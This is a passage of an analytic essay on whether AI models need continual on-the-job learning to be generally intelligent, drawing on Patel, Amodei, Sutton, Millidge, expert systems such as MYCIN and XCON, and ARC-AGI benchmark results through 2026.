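Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Sutskever spoke, has made the best-known case that most jobs require learning. By mid-2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and draft passages for the show. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave their work five out of ten. He was bothered that the score never rose. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. A model's suggestions also improved if he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it the result, but by the end of the session the model had lost everything it had picked up.

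Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No instructions would be good enough. The analogy suits physical skills better than office work, much of which is already text. Patel accepts that notes work better in software for this reason, but he had trouble even there. When a coding tool summarized a long session, it left out the reason for an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, and the model later undid the improvement.

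His second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that this was a textbook problem a model could easily be trained for. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth hiring. He argues that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He estimates that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day. He concludes that no fixed set of skills could automate even one whole job.

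The example shows that custom training is too expensive for small local tasks, not that it can't work. If a model could build the pipeline itself for a few dollars, a single laboratory might well use it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar reply under Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's own podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into a convenient product. He thought models learn less well than people because they are worse at judging whether they have done something well and because they learn less from each attempt, both of which he saw as differences of degree.

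Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of learning was what usually held models back. In 2025, programming agents did worse than people who had three hours for a task, mostly because the agents got confused. Models now finish some programming jobs that take people days, so confusion has become less of an obstacle, and a lack of learning may account for more of the remaining shortfall.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei* in February 2026. He said users of the company's coding agent seldom complained that it lacked a year's experience at their firm. It could read the firm's code into its context window and understand in one session what a new engineer might need months to absorb. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself preserves much of what earlier workers learned. Both could be right, in which case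 the need for learning on the job depends on how much of the job is recorded in writing. Little of a video editor's sense of what an audience finds dull, for example, is written down.

Amodei compares reading a million tokens of context with days or weeks of human learning. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months in a job is about 1,000 hours, only some of them spent reading. He regards lengthening the context window as an engineering problem. Patel objected that window sizes had barely grown in two years and that people found models less reliable when the windows were nearly full.

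Sceptics also doubt that text in a context window, however long, can replace changes to the weights. They imagine training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. The concepts build on one another, so eigenvectors make no sense to someone who hasn't understood matrices. A student would need weeks to absorb them, and her brain would change as she did. The model's weights would stay the same, so for every token it wrote, it would have to make sense of the book again in a limited number of steps. Optimists reply that the model could write simpler explanations for itself and build on those. Nobody has run the experiment. The dispute matters most for work that requires a whole new structure of ideas, and much less for remembering an isolated fact, such as that one supplier's refunds belong in a separate account.

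Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to think that training in advance will fall short. The big world hypothesis, as they call it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains all the other minds. A mind therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it has to keep adjusting them because the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is dealing with.

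Sutton calls it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, meaning training material that developers generate by program, because any such program is tiny compared with the world it imitates. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is any good. To generate useful data for a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, engineers would first have to work out how it should fly, which the drone could learn for itself by flying. When the interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars largely in simulation, Javed replied that large teams had to keep correcting the simulators.

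The size of the world is a good reason to expect a frozen system to make mistakes, but people make mistakes too, and employers still hire them. The world's size is also little help in estimating how much of an accountant's weekly work a model could not learn beforehand. Javed accepts training in advance but objects to stopping there. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in their argument, as Amodei does in his.

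### The comparison with expert systems

Patel's December essay quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who thinks AI companies are partly repeating the era of expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that ran on rules supplied by specialists. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge writes that forecasters usually attribute AI progress to more computing power and better algorithms, with "algorithms" covering everything that computing power doesn't explain. Millidge thinks much of this remainder is better data.

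Millidge compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, which performs far better despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. He likens this to giving an exam to two equally gifted children, one raised in the jungle and the other prepared for the exam by her parents from birth.

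Companies pay a great deal for such preparation. They hire doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and they build near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon for models to practise on. Millidge put the revenue of two data-labelling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from this work. Developers of the old expert systems wrote experts' thinking into code, whereas now experts provide worked examples and training transfers the skill to the model's weights.

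Millidge infers that models that need so much help still lack "the critical core of learning" that an AGI would have. He also thinks that covering all human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive, and would be unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. He could be right about what AGI means but wrong about jobs and the wider effects of AI. He moved his forecasts only slightly later because of this argument, and he warns that it rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

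He suggested testing the part about data by training old and new model designs on old and new data. The Dwarkesh Podcast later published a similar experiment using small models, with designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest computing budget, the newest data cut the computing needed to match the 2019 score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, while the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

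That supports Millidge's view of where progress came from, at least for small models. Large models may gain less from carefully selected text, and many design improvements mattered because they made it possible to train large models. The experiment doesn't test the comparison with expert systems, because most of the newer collections were better selections from the same web pages, without the specially commissioned examples or practice websites that Millidge had in mind.

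MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, illustrates what it took to put expertise into a program by hand. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Specialists explained how they reasoned, and the researchers turned their explanations into roughly 500 rules. Under one rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8.

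In an evaluation published in 1979, eight outside specialists reviewed treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had prescribed them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, while Stanford's own specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. But doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care, and it earned nothing. Using it meant typing answers to a long series of questions at a terminal, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for bad advice.

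XCON was a commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980. Digital sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts. XCON checked each order, added any missing cables or components and worked out where everything should go. Estimates of its savings by the mid-1980s range from about $25 million to $40 million a year.

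Digital kept releasing new products, though, and they needed new rules. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year. Staff couldn't safely change one rule in isolation, because it might interact with others a colleague had written years before. Digital eventually had to restructure the program to keep it maintainable. The experts had been right about the old computers, but XCON couldn't learn about new ones, so people had to keep updating its rules.

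A frozen language model has a similar weakness. If a tax law or a piece of office software changes, somebody has to supply new material in the context window or in the next round of training. The macrophage example shows the same problem on a small scale. Anyone who wants to train a model in advance for all the work in the economy has to keep updating it after the initial training.

The comparison fails on transfer between fields. MYCIN's rules about bacteria were useless for any other kind of medicine. The Stanford researchers reused the part of the program that applied the rules to build a system for interpreting lung tests, but they needed a lung specialist and a new set of rules. A language model uses the same weights in every field, so training in one can improve its work in another. Its developers also don't have to trace how thousands of separate rules interact, though retraining can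 damage older skills in ways that are also hard to trace.

Amodei says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic builds practice environments to get this sort of transfer, not to cover every skill. He compares the present stage to the early days of pretraining, when OpenAI's GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, did poorly on other kinds of writing. Models generalised well only after developers trained them on a broad sample of the web. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it roughly continue the pattern, though nobody had taught it that exact task. He says skills already carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

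Millidge's conclusion depends more on how far skills transfer between tasks than on anything else in the comparison. If practice on one website helped a model with a hundred others, the cost of covering the economy would fall quickly. If it helped only with that website, his estimate of the cost would be about right. Outsiders can't easily tell how much transfer occurs, because companies disclose little about what they train on, and a skill that seems to have transferred may have been in the training data.

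### Substitutes for individual learning

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He thinks AI companies' spending on teaching such skills shows they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. But it may be cheaper to teach a common skill once and copy it than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, even if each could. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says people underestimate how many of the skills in a job are specific to one workplace.

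A skill still counts as a skill if the model learned it from expensive data. If a model prepares tax returns well because accountants wrote thousands of examples for it, critics can reasonably say that this isn't general intelligence, but the model can still do the work.

The number of jobs in the economy is large but finite, so developers might cover most of them one at a time. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and so easy to collect that companies should automate those tasks within five years, even if AI made no further progress. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in the same situation. Neither showed how automating tasks would translate into automating jobs, or gave a cost per task.

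Companies could also redesign jobs to suit AI systems. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* points out that jobs are designed the way they are because people were the only workers available. If a company can train a system once to do a task with standard tools, then copy it wherever the task comes up, learning quickly on the job matters much less. For instance, laboratories could agree to prepare their slides the same way. XCON's history suggests a limit to this, since even the narrow range of VAX parts kept changing.

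Another substitute is to retrain often on everyone's experience. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested treating the whole company as the learner, with AI systems that identify which skills they lack, build the training environments and update the shared model. The company might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill. But if 10,000 copies of the model each gathered experience at a person's pace, it would still learn ten times as fast, taking about five weeks to learn a skill that takes a person a year.

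The arithmetic works only if all the copies meet the same problem. If only one copy sees a laboratory's slides, that copy would need a thousand weeks, or about 19 years, to learn a skill that takes a person a week. The same reader said the company couldn't learn to win a war this way, since it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel likes the idea of pooled learning but expects it to have diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed.

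Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor already pools experience in this way, by updating a model on data from many users. He objects that anyone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 other people. Updating a model on only one person's example tends to erase some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton thinks this problem can be solved. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding units with random weights so that the network stays able to learn. Javed thinks developers can't simply add such methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Until they do, pooled retraining can plausibly replace individual learning for skills that many workers share, but not for the local knowledge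 that Patel has in mind.

### Changing the world

In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei said that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without continual learning. He thought that broad training and learning in the context window might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", or at least for a large part of it. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, his colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. At the end of that year, the weights of released models still normally stay fixed, so Douglas was right only if notes and long context windows count as a satisfying solution.

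Patel points to the slow spread of AI through companies as a sign that AI lacks something. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that a humanlike AI would fit in even more easily, since it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. Amodei answers that large companies are slow to adopt even easy and useful products, because legal and security departments have to approve them and managers have to justify the cost. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI needs to learn after training, since adoption would be somewhat slow even if AI could already do so.

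Whether AI needs to learn after training also depends on how much change it is expected to bring. Models whose weights stay fixed in use have already changed mathematics considerably. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that an AI that needed human supervision to learn new tasks could automate 90% of intellectual labour, but couldn't improve itself and take over the world. Another reader compared the likely effects of such static systems to an industrial revolution for office work. These are guesses, but they show how a person can consider learning after training essential for the most extreme outcomes but not for very large ones.

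Some people expect AI itself to discover how to make machines learn as people do. Companies would first train an AI researcher with today's laborious methods, then have a million copies of it work on the problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century.

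But a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it. The reader who proposed treating the company as a learner also pointed out that AI would only have to speed up ordinary research. If the method is 5 to 15 years away at the present pace, models that wrote all the code and helped interpret experiments might cut that to one to three years. This is more plausible now that models have contributed to famous proofs, though checking a proof by computer costs much less than testing a new way of training large models.

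In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that a missing method might not cause much delay even without such help. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for waiting times. If the last breakthrough of a certain size came T years ago, the rule gives a probability of t / (t + T) that the next will come within t years. Language models and the design behind them were nine years old when he wrote, so the probability of an equally large advance within three years is 3 / 12, or 25%. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has the same probability of coming within about five years.

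This is a reasonable warning against assuming that AGI must be decades away if it needs a new idea. The percentages deserve little weight, because Alexander takes each from a single past interval and the rule doesn't indicate whether the next breakthrough will let machines learn continually. He thinks the actual wait may be shorter because the field has far more researchers than before.

If machines learned as well as people, the effects could be enormous. Patel points out that copies could merge what they had learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Greenblatt, writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and expected companies to use 10²⁷ in a single training run before long, more than 3,000 times as many. He thinks a run of that size would immediately produce a vastly superhuman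 system if it learned as efficiently as a human. These are good reasons to think that humanlike learning would be enough to change the world, but they don't show that it is necessary.

### Whether people are general

All these arguments treat people as the example of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are general in any meaningful sense. They think evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as moving around and understanding what we see, and that we don't notice our blind spots. An educated adult can do many things, but not play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They argue that specialising doesn't make humanity as a whole general either, since even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other people and much weaker than programs that are no longer hard to write.

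A chess program that beats Magnus Carlsen shows that human ability isn't the upper limit, but we can learn little from it about breadth. Carlsen became very strong at a game that evolution never prepared anyone for, and he could also learn to drive or to read a contract, while the program can't learn to do either.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that AI systems should specialise, but they base their argument about people on evolution and limited resources. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that, in the argument about people, they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk think the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and in their view a brain could likewise learn anything computable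 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Most possible problems aren't worth solving. Consider all the rules that turn 30 yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. There are about a billion combinations of facts, and so about 2 to the power of a billion rules. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising about a billion separate answers. No person or machine could master more than a negligible share of them. If being general required the ability to learn every possible problem, nothing would be general, and the word couldn't distinguish a person from Deep Blue. The standard that Hassabis and Musk use is too loose, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory would also meet it by running any learning program.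 A useful standard has to lie between the two and cover problems that have enough pattern to be learnable and that somebody has a reason to solve.

People also get much of their breadth from tools and from other people. Pen and paper bring them a little closer to the unlimited memory of a Turing machine, and schools teach them what earlier generations discovered. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton agreed that language and culture give people big advantages, and that the human brain is fundamentally the same machine as it was 10,000 years ago. Most of what people can do now but couldn't do then must therefore come from accumulated knowledge and tools, though using them requires a brain that learns well.

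*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* concludes that people look general partly because they live in a civilisation built around their abilities. People are very bad at surviving in the wilderness without inherited knowledge and the support of others, but they rarely have to. Language models have to use tools and do jobs designed for people, so their weaknesses are much easier to see. If we count what people can do with the help of notebooks and colleagues, it seems only fair to let a model use its notes and software when we judge its abilities.

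A commenter objected that people built their civilisation themselves. People can build a one-gigawatt power plant without language models, but the models would need people's help to build one, even with robots to do the physical work. The reply was that people have had millennia to develop tools that suit them, while developers had had perhaps two years to make tools that suit AI agents. Better tools might therefore fix many of the agents' faults, such as repeating a step that has already failed or never writing a tool for a recurring task. But people who notice a recurring task and make a tool for it are learning from experience. Agents that always needed someone else to do this for them would still lack the ability that Patel and Sutton say is missing.

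## Trials on unfamiliar tasks: do people succeed at the first attempt?

Critics of AI often give a model a new kind of puzzle, watch it fail, and conclude that it isn't generally intelligent. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, for instance, says that nobody can quantify intelligence itself, and so looks at problems that people find easy and models can't solve.

People don't master real tasks at the first attempt. Students who have only written short essays usually struggle with their first dissertation, and new drivers have far more crashes than experienced ones. We expect them to make mistakes and learn from them, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Anyone who dismisses a model after one failed attempt is using a standard that these students and drivers would also fail.

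One reader of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compared how quickly models and people learn mathematics. Models improved enormously in about two years once companies concentrated on training them for it, while mathematicians take several times as long to cover the same range of skill during their education. The reader accepted that models still learn less efficiently in some sense, since they need far more data than people do.

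### Three meanings of "one-shot"

People use "one-shot" for at least three things: learning from a single example, succeeding at the first attempt, and performing without relevant earlier experience. One often occurs without the others. A surgeon's first solo appendix operation usually succeeds, but only after she has assisted at many others. Someone learning to juggle can understand the pattern from one demonstration and still drop the balls for days.

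People are good at learning from one or a few examples. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus, writing for the OECD, points out that a human assistant can learn a routine office task without hundreds of examples, let alone millions. People are much less reliable when they first attempt a task. Adults also bring relevant experience to every first attempt, because even a very strange task draws on language, eyesight and years of handling objects.

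The objection is therefore strong against a critic who demands success at the first attempt, and stronger still if the critic also rules out related training. But it doesn't justify a model needing a thousand examples to learn what a human assistant learns from three.

### How often people solve new puzzles

Some of the best data on first attempts come from ARC, the puzzles that François Chollet created to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in the original set, ARC-AGI-1, shows about three to five pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. No two puzzles use exactly the same rule. In one that Moffitt (2025) describes in *ARC-GEN*, the input shows three pink rectangles on a cyan background, and in the output each rectangle has gained a green border and any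 holes in it have turned yellow. Moffitt says that non-experts and even children can solve the great majority of the puzzles.

Typical adults fail many ARC puzzles, even with several attempts. For the 2024 H-ARC study, researchers at New York University recruited 1,729 people online and allowed them three attempts at each puzzle. On average, people solved 76% of the puzzles in the easier training set and 64% of those in the harder evaluation set. Yet for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the answer. People can therefore look nearly perfect or rather mediocre, depending on which result a writer chooses. Scores also depend on who takes the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, lists science and engineering graduates at 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

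ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version of the test, people take about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the original set. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. People with no prior training could therefore solve every task, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports, but the average participant got only about 60% right.

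These results support the objection. A typical person fails many unfamiliar puzzles, even when the puzzles are very small and the person gets a second or third attempt. A model that failed a third of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles would have done about as well as the average person in H-ARC, so it would make little sense to treat those failures as proof that it lacked general intelligence.

### The practice people bring with them

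The same people might have done much worse if the puzzles had not drawn on what they already knew. In 2018, a group at the University of California, Berkeley tested the effect of such knowledge with a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and picks up a key. Players who had never seen the game finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then kept the rules the same but disguised the key and the ladders in some versions, and made objects hard to tell from the background in others. With enough of these cues removed, players needed more than 20 minutes. Changing the textures made almost no difference to a reinforcement-learning program, which had started with no information about what ladders are for.

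So people owe a lot of their speed at new games to what they learned elsewhere. They were still much quicker than the program in the original game, perhaps because they already knew about ladders.

Other comparisons between people and game-playing programs also fail to separate prior knowledge from learning ability. In 2015, a DeepMind program learned Atari games from the picture on the screen, with about 38 days of play for each game. The professional tester whose scores served as the human standard had practised each game for about two hours. Six years later, a program called EfficientZero reached 109% of the human score on the median game with the same two hours of play. Earlier researchers had little reason to limit practice, because a simulator can supply it with almost no effort. EfficientZero's designers did limit it, and the gap in practice between people and programs mostly disappeared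 on those games, although the designers had developed their method with Atari in mind.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed far more practice than any human player. It first imitated human games and then played against versions of itself. In January 2019 it beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0, after each of its agents had played the equivalent of up to 200 years in two weeks. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates about 29,000 hours, or 3.3 years of continuous play, so AlphaStar needed about 60 times as much practice.

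Komincz then won a live match against a newer version, which had to move its view around the map as people do. AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed during a match, so it couldn't adapt to him, while he could use what he had noticed in the first five games. But the newer version had also trained for only a week, and one match isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference. Despite its slow learning, AlphaStar later ranked above 99.8% of active players.

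A fair comparison between people and AI has to count what people learn in childhood. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts teenagers, who learn to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. But a 16-year-old has also spent roughly 80,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what pedestrians want and how to read signs. Driving lessons add about 0.1% to that total. Waymo also aims to crash much less often than newly qualified teenagers do.

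Language is a harder case for machines, because people learn it during childhood itself. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the usual method of building language models can't give them a reasonable command of a language from only millions of tokens. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large models on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the gap, because the trillions of tokens also cover law, chemistry and dozens of other languages. Researchers have found that small models trained on 100 million words learn a good deal of grammar but know far less about the world than a 13-year-old.

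Evolution might also count as practice. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that evolution may have favoured fast learning itself, but it had very little room to store facts. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it unrelated to the brain, while the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up around 800 gigabytes. Evolution probably supplied a good method of learning and some useful starting assumptions. Its closest counterpart in AI is the work of the researchers who design learning methods, and childhood is a closer counterpart to pretraining than evolution is.

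How much prior learning to count depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who wants to know whether a person or a model will pick up a new task faster can ignore what each learned before and measure from the first day on the task. A scientist comparing two methods of learning has to count everything that went into each, as Chollet's formula does by dividing by priors and experience. Critics often mix the two approaches by counting a teenager's learning from the first driving lesson but a machine's from the start of training.

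### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, in March 2026. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

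The designers wanted the games to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has. The games contain objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity, and things that seem to pursue goals, but no words, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

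The score depends on how many actions a model takes, compared with a person who was also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the model)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25% on that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but the surplus can't make up for levels it didn't finish.

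The foundation counted actions because the two best entries at a preview competition in 2025 mostly searched through possible moves for a winning combination. A program that wins this way has learned little about the game, and counting actions penalises it heavily. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is not penalised.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly players learn during their first encounter with a game, so much of the objection about first attempts doesn't apply to it. A player encounters each game only once but makes dozens or hundreds of moves in it, each with a visible result. People may restart a level as often as they like, so they can fail, learn why and win. The score only records how many moves they took.

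The human results come from 486 members of the public, who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They were paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had 90 minutes, with up to 30 minutes for any one game, and played about nine games each, at a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt. The foundation also compared their play with the fewest actions anyone would need after fully understanding a game. The difference measures the extra actions they took while exploring, and it shows that even the successful players were learning as they went.

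*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games. The foundation tried out 414 candidates, and the final sets contain 135. It had ten people try each game and accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% follows from how it selected games. If each player had only a one-in-four chance of finishing, a game would still pass this test about 76% of the time. Many of the games had six or more players finish, so the typical player probably did better than one in four.

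The baseline for the score also excludes people who got stuck. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses roughly the middle one. A model that scores 100% has therefore finished every level of every game and, averaged over each game, been at least about as efficient as a typical successful player. It may have taken more actions than the baseline on some levels if it made up for that by taking fewer on others.

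### From below 1% to 100%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the best models could barely play it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. These scores were strong evidence that language models can't learn new things, but that evidence held up for less than six months.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. As it played, it wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Its weights stayed fixed, so in-context learning was enough to match or beat people in these games.

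Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the foundation released in December. The table adds the earlier results for comparison.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
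| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The two columns differ in how much of its reasoning the model keeps between moves. To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each new grid and carries out its moves. In the standard set-up, the model can pass notes to itself from one move to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The other set-up keeps that reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long.

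OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple puzzles. Letting the model keep its reasoning and compressing long histories tripled its score. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

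OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is good. The people at the test centre remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the scores with reasoning kept are more comparable to the human results. The standard scores are still useful because they measure how well a model selects what to write down before losing everything else, as models must do in many real products.

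### Eyesight, harnesses and practice

Several people objected that the early results measured perception more than learning. A person sees the coloured grid at a glance, while a model may receive it as 4,096 separate values, plus another 4,096 after each move. After 100 moves, it has more than 400,000 values to track. Critics had raised a similar objection to the older puzzles, where models did worst on very large grids.

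The foundation replied with an experiment that used a harness Duke University researchers had built while looking at three of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so the foundation concluded that the model had no trouble perceiving the grids. This doesn't quite follow, because the harness let the model write Python programs to search and transform the record of past moves, and a program can make up for poor perception. Later scores are stronger evidence. Models that received the same games and kept their reasoning played them about as well as people, so neither the format nor perception prevents current models from playing well.

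The same experiment gave the foundation a reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with the Duke harness and without it. People who build such a harness may put their own understanding of the games into it, in which case the score partly measures their understanding.

NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which anyone can study. The foundation itself has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. NVIDIA's system surely does something cleverer, but we can't tell how much cleverer from a perfect score on these games.

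Developers can also train a model for the test's format. The foundation thinks this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning, so it had almost certainly seen many such puzzles before. Practice material is easy to make. Moffitt's program generates new examples for all 400 original training puzzles, and he used it to produce 100,000 examples for a programming contest. A company could also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times.

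The yearly ARC Prize competition shows how far this kind of preparation can go. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a winning entry that scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using large amounts of synthetic data and some extra training on each puzzle's examples before answering. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The score came from the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so the system can't have memorised the answers. Faisal also mentions an entry trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, which scored 36% on the public leaderboard.

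A program built to solve ARC puzzles may solve them very well and be able to do nothing else. This is a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A person who does well on ARC puzzles can probably also learn to use a new cash register, but we can't assume this about the program.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against targeted practice. Its 110 private games cover a wider range of rules than the 25 public ones and overlap with them very little, so practice on the public games should help less. The foundation also tests general-purpose models instead of specially built ones. But developers had months to train on games of the same general type, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise in scores from 0.5% to 100% came from that training rather than from models getting better at learning.

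If a company did train its model on thousands of invented grid games, the model would resemble a person who has played video games since childhood. The foundation's panel no doubt included some people like that, so it would be odd to disqualify the model but not them. Still, we would know only that the model can quickly learn new games of a type it has practised. We would have to find out whether it can do the same with something less familiar.

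### Counting improvement instead of first attempts

Given this objection, we need a standard that allows early failures but still distinguishes a system that learns from one that doesn't. Suppose two systems each get several attempts at the same kind of task and receive the result after each attempt. Their chances of success on each attempt are as follows.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
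| Non-learner | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
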